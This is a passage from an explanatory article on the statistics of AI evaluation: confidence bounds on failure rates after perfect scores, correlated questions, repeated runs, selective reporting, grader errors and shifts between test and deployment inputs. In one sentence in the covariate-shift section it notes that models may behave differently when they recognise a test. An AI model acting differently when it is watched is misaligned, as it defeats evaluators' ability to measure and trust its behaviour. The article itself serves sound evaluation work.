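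This method requires the analyst to choose two rates instead of one. As a check, the analyst can compare the higher rate with zero, which gives the largest possible shift in the odds. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that shift is only 2.7-fold. A perfect run of 1,000 is therefore only weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%, whichever rate the analyst compares it with.

A test with one mistake can still favour the lower of two failure rates. If the model gets 999 of 1,000 questions right, the likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% is 0.013, which strongly favours 0.5%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to make ten mistakes. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 1.21, which slightly favours 0.1%.

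Kaur separately tabulates the probability of "false certification", the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers produces none during the test. This is 1 minus the power defined above. The table includes these values:

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
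| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so even that suite would miss a harm rate of 0.01% about four times in five.

A false certification rate of 59.4% doesn't mean that 59.4% of models with a clean result are unsafe, since that share also depends on how many of the tested models were unsafe. Calling a certification false also assumes that a harm rate of 0.1% is unacceptable, and whether it is depends on how the model will be used.

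### Comparing two models

Kaur also reports much lower power figures for a different task, showing that one model is safer than another. The figures come from 8,000 simulated comparisons at each setting between a model with a 1% rate of harmful answers and a model with half that rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a standard test detects the improvement only 22.6% of the time. With 2,100 prompts, it does so 59.3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

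With 1,000 questions for each model, the power would be roughly 36%. On average, the two models would make ten and five mistakes, but chance alone typically moves the gap between those counts by about four, so a gap of five is hard to tell from luck. Because the 1% model averages ten mistakes, the same number of questions has a 99.996% chance of exposing at least one. As Kaur notes, a benchmark can be too small to compare two models and still large enough to put a useful limit on the failure rate of one.

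A comparison that finds no significant difference also doesn't show that the models are equally good. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one made smaller so that it is cheaper to run, was equivalent to the original. None of the claims came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 school mathematics questions. Their average scores were only 0.58 percentage points apart, but on an average of 17.7% of the questions, one version was right and the other was wrong. At that level of disagreement, Singh calculates that an evaluation would need 2,730 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the scores are within two percentage points of each other, even if the true difference is zero.

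The comparison is easier when two models both have perfect scores on the same 1,000 questions. The difference between their failure rates can't be larger than the share of questions on which exactly one of them fails. There were no such questions in the test, so the exact 95% upper bound on that share is 0.299%. The analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the two failure rates are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. But one model could still fail ten times as often as the other, for example at rates of 0.2% and 0.02%.

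## Dependent questions, repeated runs and marking errors

The exact bound of 0.299% assumes that the 1,000 correct answers are independent trials and that every answer was marked accurately. Many evaluations don't meet these assumptions, because their questions come in batches of near-copies, developers ask one question several times or rerun the whole test, and graders miss some wrong answers. Each of these can make a perfect score more likely at a given failure rate, which raises the bound.

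### A hundred templates with ten variants each

Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 100 templates with ten variants each, and the analyst picked the templates at random from a large stock to estimate the failure rate over the whole stock. Each template is a cluster, a group of items whose outcomes tend to agree. A model that misreads one question about fish and remoras will probably misread the next one too, so ten correct answers on one template are weaker evidence than ten correct answers on unrelated questions.

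The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how strongly outcomes agree across variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, the variants are independent and the 95% bound is 0.30%. If ρ is 1, the ten variants always agree, so the test has effectively 100 independent trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%.

For values in between, the analyst needs a model of how templates differ. The usual choice is the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. Within a template, the variants then fail independently at that rate. The correlation is 1/(a + b + 1) for a Beta(a, b) distribution, so a correlation of 0.5 means that a = p and b = 1 − p. The chance of ten correct answers on one template works out as

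(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10).

The first variant of a template has chance p of exposing a failure. After nine correct answers, the tenth variant has a chance of p/10. The probability that all ten answers are correct is the product of each variant's chance of a correct answer. Raising that product to the 100th power, for the 100 templates, and setting it equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of 1.02%. For small p, each template counts as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 independent questions, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 293 independent ones.

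Many analysts use a shortcut called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template. With 10 variants and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing 1,000 by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of 182, for which the exact formula gives a bound of 1.63%.

| Correlation within templates | Effective sample from the design effect | Bound from the design effect | Beta-binomial bound |
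|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.63% | 1.02% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 2.69% | 2.29% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The two methods disagree because the design effect corrects the variance of the number of failures, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing none. When failures are rare and ρ is 0.5, a template with any failures has 3.4 of them on average. The design effect is higher, at 5.5, because the variance gives extra weight to the templates with the most failures. But one failure in a template is enough to rule out a perfect score, and eight more make no difference. Kaur therefore calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and advises against using an effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The shortcut does err on the safe side here.

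The 1.02% bound depends on the shape of the beta distribution as well as on the correlation. If the model instead handles most templates flawlessly and fails on about half the variants of a few bad ones, the correlation can again be 0.5, but the bound is about 1.5%. Only the 2.95% bound holds for any pattern of failures.

If the analyst cares only about these 100 templates and drew the variants at random within each, the 0.30% bound still holds for the average failure rate across the 100, however much their individual rates differ. It also holds for the whole stock of templates if the analyst picks a new template at random for every question, because the loss of information comes from using each chosen template ten times.

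### Why a perfect score cannot reveal the correlation

Analysts estimate a correlation ρ by comparing how much outcomes vary between templates with how much they vary within them. A perfect run has no variation of either kind. If the failure rate is zero, the data fit ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 equally well.

The usual correction for dependent questions is clustered standard errors. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, the calculation adds the product of the two scores' deviations from the average to the variance. After a perfect run every deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, as the Wald interval does.

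Bowyer and colleagues tested this correction in simulations with clustered questions. They gave each artificial benchmark an overall accuracy and a parameter d controlling how much accuracy varied between clusters, then drew each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution. In this model the correlation is 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 is the middle case above. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard errors gave correct coverage on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian analysis based on the beta-binomial model gave correct coverage at every sample size.

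That analysis had an advantage because it assumed the same model and priors that had generated the data. After a perfect score, the prior for d matters a great deal. With the priors Bowyer and colleagues used, 1,000 correct answers on the 100 templates give a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%. This is well above the 1.02% limit for a known correlation of 0.5, because the prior allows correlations close to 1.

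A better source is a model that did make mistakes on the same templates, such as an earlier version of the one under test. Correlations measured on real benchmarks vary enormously:

- De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment. They put the effective sample at about 130, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between questions from the same rule. If a model answered all 6,690 correctly, the naive bound would be 0.045%, and the bound from 130 trials would be 2.3%.
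- *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at differences between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject benchmark, with its 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation was only 0.001. But with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of nearly 2, and for one pair of models, whose gap came mainly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

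The second result is about gaps between models, which can cluster differently from one model's failures, but it shows that a tiny correlation can matter when the clusters are large.

Some benchmarks have no templates that can be used to cluster questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and uses the number of groups as the number of independent samples. This is a sensible starting point, but a model may fail only some of the questions in a group, or fail questions in different groups because they depend on the same weak skill.

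An analyst with no relevant data can set ρ = 1 and count one trial per template. This is the only choice that needs no assumption about the variants, but with 100 templates it raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate to about 3%.

### New questions and repeated answers

Evaluators often ask each question several times because a model's answers vary. The 1,000 answers might then come from 200 questions with five attempts each, in which case each question forms a cluster.

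In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra attempts add. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74.

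Treating all the runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems of the same kind. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because its calculation counted stable differences in difficulty as random noise. So whether repeats help depends on the target. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise distinguishes variance from the choice of questions from variance from the model's random choice of words. More runs reduce only the second kind. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%.

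Applied to a perfect score, a correlation of 0.74 gives these bounds under the beta-binomial model:

| Test | Answers | 95% bound for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, asked once | 200 | 1.49% |
| 200 questions, asked five times | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| 1,000 questions, asked once | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The middle row is only a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation on problems that the models often failed, and they used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a model's remaining failures are occasional slips, the correlation would be lower and repeated runs would provide more information.

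Repeated runs are still useful for finding questions that a model gets wrong only some of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent a small open model the same safety-related prompts 100 times each. Even at temperature 0, where answers should hardly vary, 5.5% of the responses were failures, rising to 7.6% at temperature 1. A prompt that fails 5.5% of the time will pass three attempts in a row 84% of the time, but 100 in a row only 0.3% of the time. In a fuller account, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater cautions that repeated responses may be correlated even for a single prompt, for instance because of temporary server conditions, and that this could make the uncertainty estimates optimistic.

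Published results don't always make clear which unit they count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. On 328 held-out prompts, the card reports four cases in which Claude 2's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts once, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

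The card reports that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts showed the problem. This is direct evidence of correlation, because if all 328 prompts had the same low failure rate, one of them would rarely fail half the time. If there had been no harmful cases, the bound would have been 0.91% with prompts as trials, but treating all 1,640 responses as independent would have given 0.18%.

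Kaur extends the point to human testers who adapt their attacks. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires a different tester or a new random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

### Reruns, selection and reused benchmarks

Rerunning a whole test causes a different problem if only the best run gets reported. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 36.8% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random questions. If the developer tries five times with new questions each time, the chance of at least one perfect run is

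1 − (1 − 0.368)^5 = 89.9%.

If a developer runs the evaluation several times and reports only a perfect run, the 95% bound calculated from that run no longer has 95% confidence. A model whose failure rate is just above 0.299% gets a perfect run about 5% of the time in one attempt, but gets at least one perfect run 22.6% of the time in five attempts. To restore 95% confidence after five attempts, the developer would have to report a bound of about 0.46%.

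Keeping the other four runs is better still. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% makes about five mistakes in 5,000 questions. If it makes exactly five, the pooled 95% bound is 0.21%, which is lower than the bound from the perfect run alone and takes every run into account.

Rerunning the same 1,000 questions gives the developer less chance of a lucky perfect score, unless all the model's failures are random slips. In that case, five reruns again have a 90% chance of including a perfect one. If the model instead always fails on particular questions, every rerun gives the same result and the chance stays near 37%. Selection also occurs without reruns when a developer tests five versions of a model, or five wordings of the instructions, and publishes the best score.

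Using the benchmark during development does more damage, because the model changes in response to the questions. Suppose a model fails on 1% of a generator's 100,000 possible questions and gets ten wrong on a fixed test of 1,000. If the developer corrects only those ten answers, the score rises to 100%, but the failure rate falls only from 1% to 0.99%. The usual formula would now put the rate below 0.30%. A new draw of 1,000 questions, which the generator can easily produce, would yield at least one wrong answer more than 99.99% of the time.

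In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a self-improving system can accept a change that doesn't help. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates, run so many tests that one wrongly passes a change, or design later candidates around earlier results on the same questions. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests handle the first two but fail on the third, because they assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates.

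In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. The evaluation set stayed the same throughout. Up to 20.7% of the changes that the comparison methods accepted failed to improve results on separate held-out data. Their method, REUSE, accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

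In REUSE, the proposing model receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, never the scores or the questions. This limits how much information about the evaluation set can leak into later proposals. The method then divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. Suppose a developer tests up to ten versions on one set of 1,000 questions and stops at the first perfect score. If the developer learns only "not perfect" from each earlier test, only one sequence of decisions can lead to the tenth version, so the Bonferroni correction for ten bounds is enough. It again gives a bound of 0.53%. If the developer sees which questions the model got wrong, no such correction is available.

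### When more successes mean less confidence

A very long record without failures can be a reason for suspicion. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) consider assessors who doubt that successive tests are independent. In their model, x is the chance that any one test fails, and λ is the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is larger, in which case failures come in bursts.

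In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system with x = 0.1% then has a 99.9% chance of succeeding on every test, however many are run, and a 0.1% chance of failing them all.

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it is no higher than 0.01%, and gives a 1% probability to positively correlated tests. Salako and Zhao derive the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with such beliefs. For these figures, their formula gives:

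| Tests without a failure | Lowest justified confidence that the rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.4% |
| 5,000 | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 96.5% |
| 30,000 | 78.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% |

Confidence rises at first because the successes are evidence against ordinary systems with high failure rates. But a system that fails once in 10,000 tests would almost certainly have failed by the 100,000th. The remaining explanation is that the tests are so dependent on one another that they all give the same result, in which case they provide almost no information about the failure rate.

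A few failures can then allow the assessor to reach higher confidence. One failure among many successes rules out λ = 1, because the outcomes don't all agree. If the assessor's prior confidence in a low failure rate was strong enough, a long run of later successes can bring confidence close to 100%. But each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and an assessor who began with a strong belief in positive correlation may never regain any confidence.

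The collapse in the table depends on a worst case that places the whole 75% at a failure rate of exactly 0.01%, although the assessor may well believe the rate is lower. If the assessor can justify 75% confidence that the system never fails, the lowest confidence keeps rising towards 98.7% with more successes. Salako and Zhao consider this plausible for a simple reactor protection system but implausible for a self-driving car.

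Small doubts about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be perfect passes 100,000 tests. The 99% bound on its failure rate is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 10% if the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%.

Total agreement between tests seems implausible for arithmetic questions asked in separate conversations. Salako and Zhao give more ordinary explanations for a record suspiciously free of failures. The program that generates the tests may have a fault that keeps it from producing the inputs on which the system fails, or the program that checks the answers may not report failures.

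### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose a grader catches a share s of the model's failures and never marks a correct answer wrong. Recorded failures then occur at a rate of s × p, and the chance of recording none is (1 − sp)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact bound divided by s, or about

3/(sn).

If the grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for 1,000 correct answers rises from 0.30% to 0.37%. If it catches 50%, the bound is 0.60%. A grader that passes every answer catches no failures, so its results can't support a bound.

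A program can mark school arithmetic by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, so s should be close to 1. Automatic checks are weaker for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that the hidden tests they used to judge programs are not exhaustive, so a faulty program can pass. For open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general formula for such a judge:

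recorded failure rate = f + (s − f) × p,

where f is the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly marks as failures. False alarms make a perfect record harder to achieve, so in principle they lower the bound. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1%, it falls from 0.37% to 0.25%. Taking credit for this is risky, because a slight overestimate of f can wipe out most of the bound. Setting f to zero is the safe choice after a perfect score.

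Feng and colleagues estimate s and f by having people label a small sample of answers, then widen the margin of error to allow for the uncertainty in both. In their tests, this uncertainty reduced power considerably compared with a judge whose error rates were known exactly. Their method also relies on a normal approximation. With a flawless judge and 1,000 correct answers, it would certify any failure limit above 0.270%, which is the one-sided Wilson limit and slightly too low. The approximation matters much less at the 25% limit they use as an illustration.

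Rare failures make s hard to estimate from ordinary answers. If a model fails once in 1,000 questions, a labelled sample of 100 answers will usually contain no failures for the judge to catch or miss. The analyst can plant wrong answers instead. If the judge catches all 50 planted answers, the same zero-failure calculation gives 97.5% confidence that s is at least 92.9%. Combining this with the 97.5% upper bound of 0.368% on the recorded failure rate gives an overall 95% upper bound of 0.40% on the model's true failure rate. The calculation assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the model's own, so it doesn't hold if they are crude.

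Sometimes the analyst knows only a range for the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds this range into the estimate of the failure rate, which reduces the estimate's variance but adds a small bias. For a bound after a perfect score, the analyst can use the lowest plausible s. If the lowest plausible s is 60%, the bound is 0.50%.

Having the same judge mark the answers again adds less information than an independent marking would, because its ratings of the same item tend to be correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten ratings of each item. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their data, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings carried as much information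 as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If a judge misses 20% of failures, three independent markings would all miss 0.8% of them, but with a correlation of 0.7 in the beta-binomial model, all three would miss 13%.

Ignoring this correlation also makes estimates of a judge's error rates unreliable when they are based on repeated ratings alone. When Zhang and Martinez used a model that treated the ratings as independent, its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted (1 − s) excluded the value from human labels in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial version raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data.

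Human checking works better if it starts with the answers marked correct. Analysts naturally recheck answers marked wrong, which can remove false alarms but never finds a wrong answer that was marked correct. A perfect score leaves only the 1,000 answers marked correct to check.

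## From test questions to unseen inputs

If the questions are independent and the marking is accurate, 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 put the failure rate below 0.299% with 95% confidence. Developers usually want to know how often a model will fail on new inputs, and the bound applies to those only if they come from the same generator as the test questions.

### What "unseen" can mean

If an unseen input is a new question from the generator, the bound applies directly, but only to the average failure rate over questions. For a template with 100,000 possible questions, a failure rate of 0.299% could mean that the model always fails on 299 of them. The failures of gpt-oss-20b-low on the juggler template mostly involved the fraction 2/7, so its error rate on a worksheet full of sevenths could be far higher than its average.

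An unseen input may instead come from a different distribution. The distribution of inputs that the model receives in use, called the deployment distribution, rarely matches the test distribution. People make spelling mistakes, use awkward numbers and put two problems in one message. The 1,000 correct answers place no limit on the failure rate for such inputs unless the analyst specifies how the two distributions are related.

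Or someone may have chosen the input because it might make the model fail. An average is then of little use, because a person looking for a wrong answer needs to find only one of the 299 questions and can then ask it repeatedly. Kaur makes a similar point about harmful answers. A clean test barely distinguishes a model that cannot produce a particular harmful answer under any prompting from one that rarely does, because both would usually pass. A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce is much better evidence of what the model can produce.

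Failures can also appear in use when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) distinguishes the effect of a changed distribution from that of scale. A deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluation contained. A model that fails once in 10,000 questions would usually pass the 1,000-question test, but would make about 100 mistakes in a million new questions from the same generator. A trial release to a small group of users would give developers a better idea of the deployment distribution, but can't show how it will change later.

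### What the interval means for a fixed benchmark

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, like AIME 2025, so it is less obvious what a confidence interval refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on the fixed list and "generalized accuracy" for its performance on all potential questions similar to those on the list.

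If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, 1,000 correct answers settle its benchmark accuracy at 100%, and there is nothing left to estimate. If its answers vary, it may have been lucky on some questions. Let q₁ be its chance of failing on the first question, q₂ on the second, and so on. The chance of a perfect run is

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q₁₀₀₀).

For a given average chance of failure, this product is largest when all the chances are equal, so it can't exceed (1 − average)^1000. If the average were above 0.299%, a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time. The usual figure therefore also bounds how often the model would fail if the analyst ran the same list again, even if the questions weren't chosen at random.

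A claim about generalized accuracy requires something like random selection. Its confidence interval must also be wider than the one for the fixed list, as with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed list without differing significantly on the wider population.

Anthropic says that an evaluation's conclusions should generally carry over to a new evaluation whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty. That condition is reasonable, but people may be poor judges of whether a new set of questions meets it. NIST's researchers estimated how hard 22 models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels from the questions' writers. So a new set of questions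 that looks equally hard to its writers may be harder for the model.

Benchmark developers can avoid some of this guesswork. If they write 10,000 questions and publish a random 1,000, a perfect score on the published questions gives a bound on the error rate for all 10,000. The bound depends on random selection, so it doesn't apply if they publish the 1,000 they like best.

### From the failure rate in the test to the rate in use

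Engineers who test safety software have long faced the same problem. They call the mix of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) wrote that one of the main problems in the field is that test results depend on one particular profile. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, states that its statistical tests assume, among other things, that the test data match the inputs in operation.

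When the two don't match, the analyst can still get a bound by limiting how different they are. Sort all inputs into kinds. Kind 1 makes up a share t₁ of the test distribution and a share u₁ of use, and the model fails on it with probability q₁. The other kinds have their own shares and probabilities. The two overall failure rates are

in the test: p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

in use: u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + …

Now suppose that no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in the test, so that u₁ ≤ W × t₁, u₂ ≤ W × t₂, and so on. Replacing each u with the larger W × t gives

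failure rate in use ≤ W × (t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …) = W × p.

An analyst who knows W can multiply the exact bound by it:

| Largest ratio, W | 95% bound on the failure rate in use after 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (same mix) | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.60% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 15.0% |
| 335 or more | none below 100% |

The derivation uses the same q for each kind in both lines. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses the standard name for this assumption, covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input doesn't. The kinds must therefore be narrow enough for q to be the same in testing and in use. "Questions about fish" is too broad if users' questions contain longer and more awkward measurements than the generator's questions do. Models may also behave differently when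 they recognise a test, which would make the assumption false even for identical questions.

Suppose a model fails whenever the length of the fish includes a fraction of a foot, and never otherwise. Such questions make up 0.1% of the test distribution but 5% of use. The model has a 36.8% chance of answering all 1,000 test questions correctly, yet it fails on 5% of users' questions. W is 50 here, and 50 × 0.1% = 5%, so the inequality is an equality. This happens because all the failures are on the kind of question with the largest ratio.

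An analyst who knew only that W was 50 would report a bound of 15.0% after the perfect run. This bound holds, since the true rate is 5%, but few developers would find it reassuring. An analyst who also knew which questions become more common could lower the bound on the failure rate in use to about 5.2%. Even if the model failed on every question with a fractional length, those questions would contribute only 5 percentage points, and the bound of 0.299% on the test failure rate leaves at most another 0.19 points for all the other questions.

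Testing on questions from actual use would be much better. A sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of exposing this failure, while the same chance would require 2,995 questions from the generator.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls a limit on every ratio "a stringent condition". It also considers a weaker condition, which limits the average of the squared ratio over the test distribution to some number V². Applied to failure rates, this gives a bound of V × √p, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, V² is about 3.4, and the bound after 1,000 correct answers is 10.1%, somewhat better than 15.0%. But halving this bound takes four times as many questions.

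Without some limit on the ratios, a perfect score doesn't bound the failure rate in use. Kaur shows this with a hypothetical model whose failures are all on questions that are arbitrarily rare in the test and arbitrarily common in use. If a kind of question appears once in a million test questions but makes up half of use, a model that always fails on it, and only on it, has a 99.9% chance of passing the 1,000-question test but fails half its users' requests. If the generator can't produce that kind of question, the model is certain to pass, and W is infinite.

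Even if some inputs fall outside the generator's range, the analyst can still bound the failure rate by limiting how common those inputs could be. If they make up at most 2% of use, and W is at most 3 for everything else, the failure rate in use is at most 2% + 3 × 0.299%, or 2.9%. Most of that figure comes from the untested 2%, which extra questions from the generator wouldn't reduce.

### Testing for an uncertain mix

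The analyst seldom knows the deployment distribution exactly, but can choose how many questions of each kind to ask. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what follows for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the system passes all n₁ tests of kind 1, all n₂ tests of kind 2, and so on, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use is approximately

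3 × the largest value of u/n,

where u is a kind's share of use and n is the number of tests of that kind. The kind with the fewest tests relative to its use sets the bound. This is because the worst case puts all the failures where the tests were least likely to find them.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of input, one of which got only six tests. If the test shares match actual use, the bound is 0.10%. If the kind with six tests makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, and the most common kind is correspondingly rarer, W is 51 and the formula gives 5.1% for the same system and test results. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the approximation is poor for a kind with only six tests.

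Adding tests of the right kinds reverses most of this increase in the bound. Suppose any one of the five kinds might be up to ten percentage points more common in use than expected. Adding 300 tests of the neglected kind lowers the worst-case bound to about 0.23%, which is then set by another kind with relatively few tests. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps the bound at the original 0.10%, but increases the total number of tests by half.

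Protecting very rare kinds of input can take few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests for each. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 4,600 tests, and guaranteeing at least five tests for each of 50 rare kinds adds at most 250. The protection covers a rare kind only while it makes up no more than about one input in 920 in use, the share that five tests in 4,600 represent.

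An analyst who knows less about what users ask needs more test questions. Suppose users' arithmetic questions fall into ten kinds, and the analyst can say only that no kind makes up more than half of use. Keeping the bound at 0.3% then takes about 500 correct answers on each kind, or 5,000 in total. If a single kind might make up all of use, each kind needs about 1,000. Both figures assume that the ten kinds cover everything users ask and that the test questions fairly represent each kind.

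Reweighting existing results can't replace the extra tests after a perfect score. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting when the test cases don't match the mix of inputs expected in operation. The analyst multiplies each class's results by its expected frequency and adds them up. This is sensible when some tests have failed. With no failures, every class has an observed failure rate of zero, so a class with six tests looks as safe as one with 1,500, and any weighted average is also zero.

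### How much the failure rate moves with the inputs

All this matters if test questions often differ from real inputs and models fail at different rates on the two. Researchers have evidence for both, although some of it is weaker than it first looks.

Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two methods, one based on the words used and one on embeddings, gave nearly the same result. Average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and users' queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other roughly as much as from the users' queries, so neither can be assumed to match the real mix of inputs.

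This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never meant them to. Kaur notes that the collection contains ordinary queries, whereas a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks. AdvBench could resemble those attacks even if it is unlike everyday conversation, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with. W can't be read off a similarity score either, because it depends on the kind of input that the test underrepresents most, which an average can easily hide. A shift towards ordinary queries might well lower the rate of harmful answers, since most people aren't asking for anything harmful.

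*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) makes a more direct comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The researchers suggested that the models might have seen the originals in training, and concluded that language models "are not performing formal reasoning".

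The statistics don't support such a strong conclusion. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalysed the results, testing each model separately. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Tests on two groups of seven largely unrelated models gave weak evidence of a general decline (two-sided p-values of 0.047 and 0.078).

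With only 100 original questions, though, these tests had little statistical power. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the new versions. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 80.2% to 93.0%, so a real drop of six points could easily go undetected.

The reanalysis also found that the new questions may have been harder. The original paper printed only one template in full. That template draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, but the GSM8K question it came from has 62, so the template can't produce the original question. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes. From a separate addition experiment, the reanalysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. For Llama-3-8B, the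 estimates were 99.0% and 98.2%. A new set of questions can therefore change the failure rate even when the reasoning required stays the same, though one template can't explain the whole decline.

The result for irrelevant information held up well. All 25 models did significantly worse on questions that included it than on the originals. An analyst can't detect this weakness with a generator that never adds irrelevant details, however many questions they draw from it. These were 2024 models, most of them small, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the effect.

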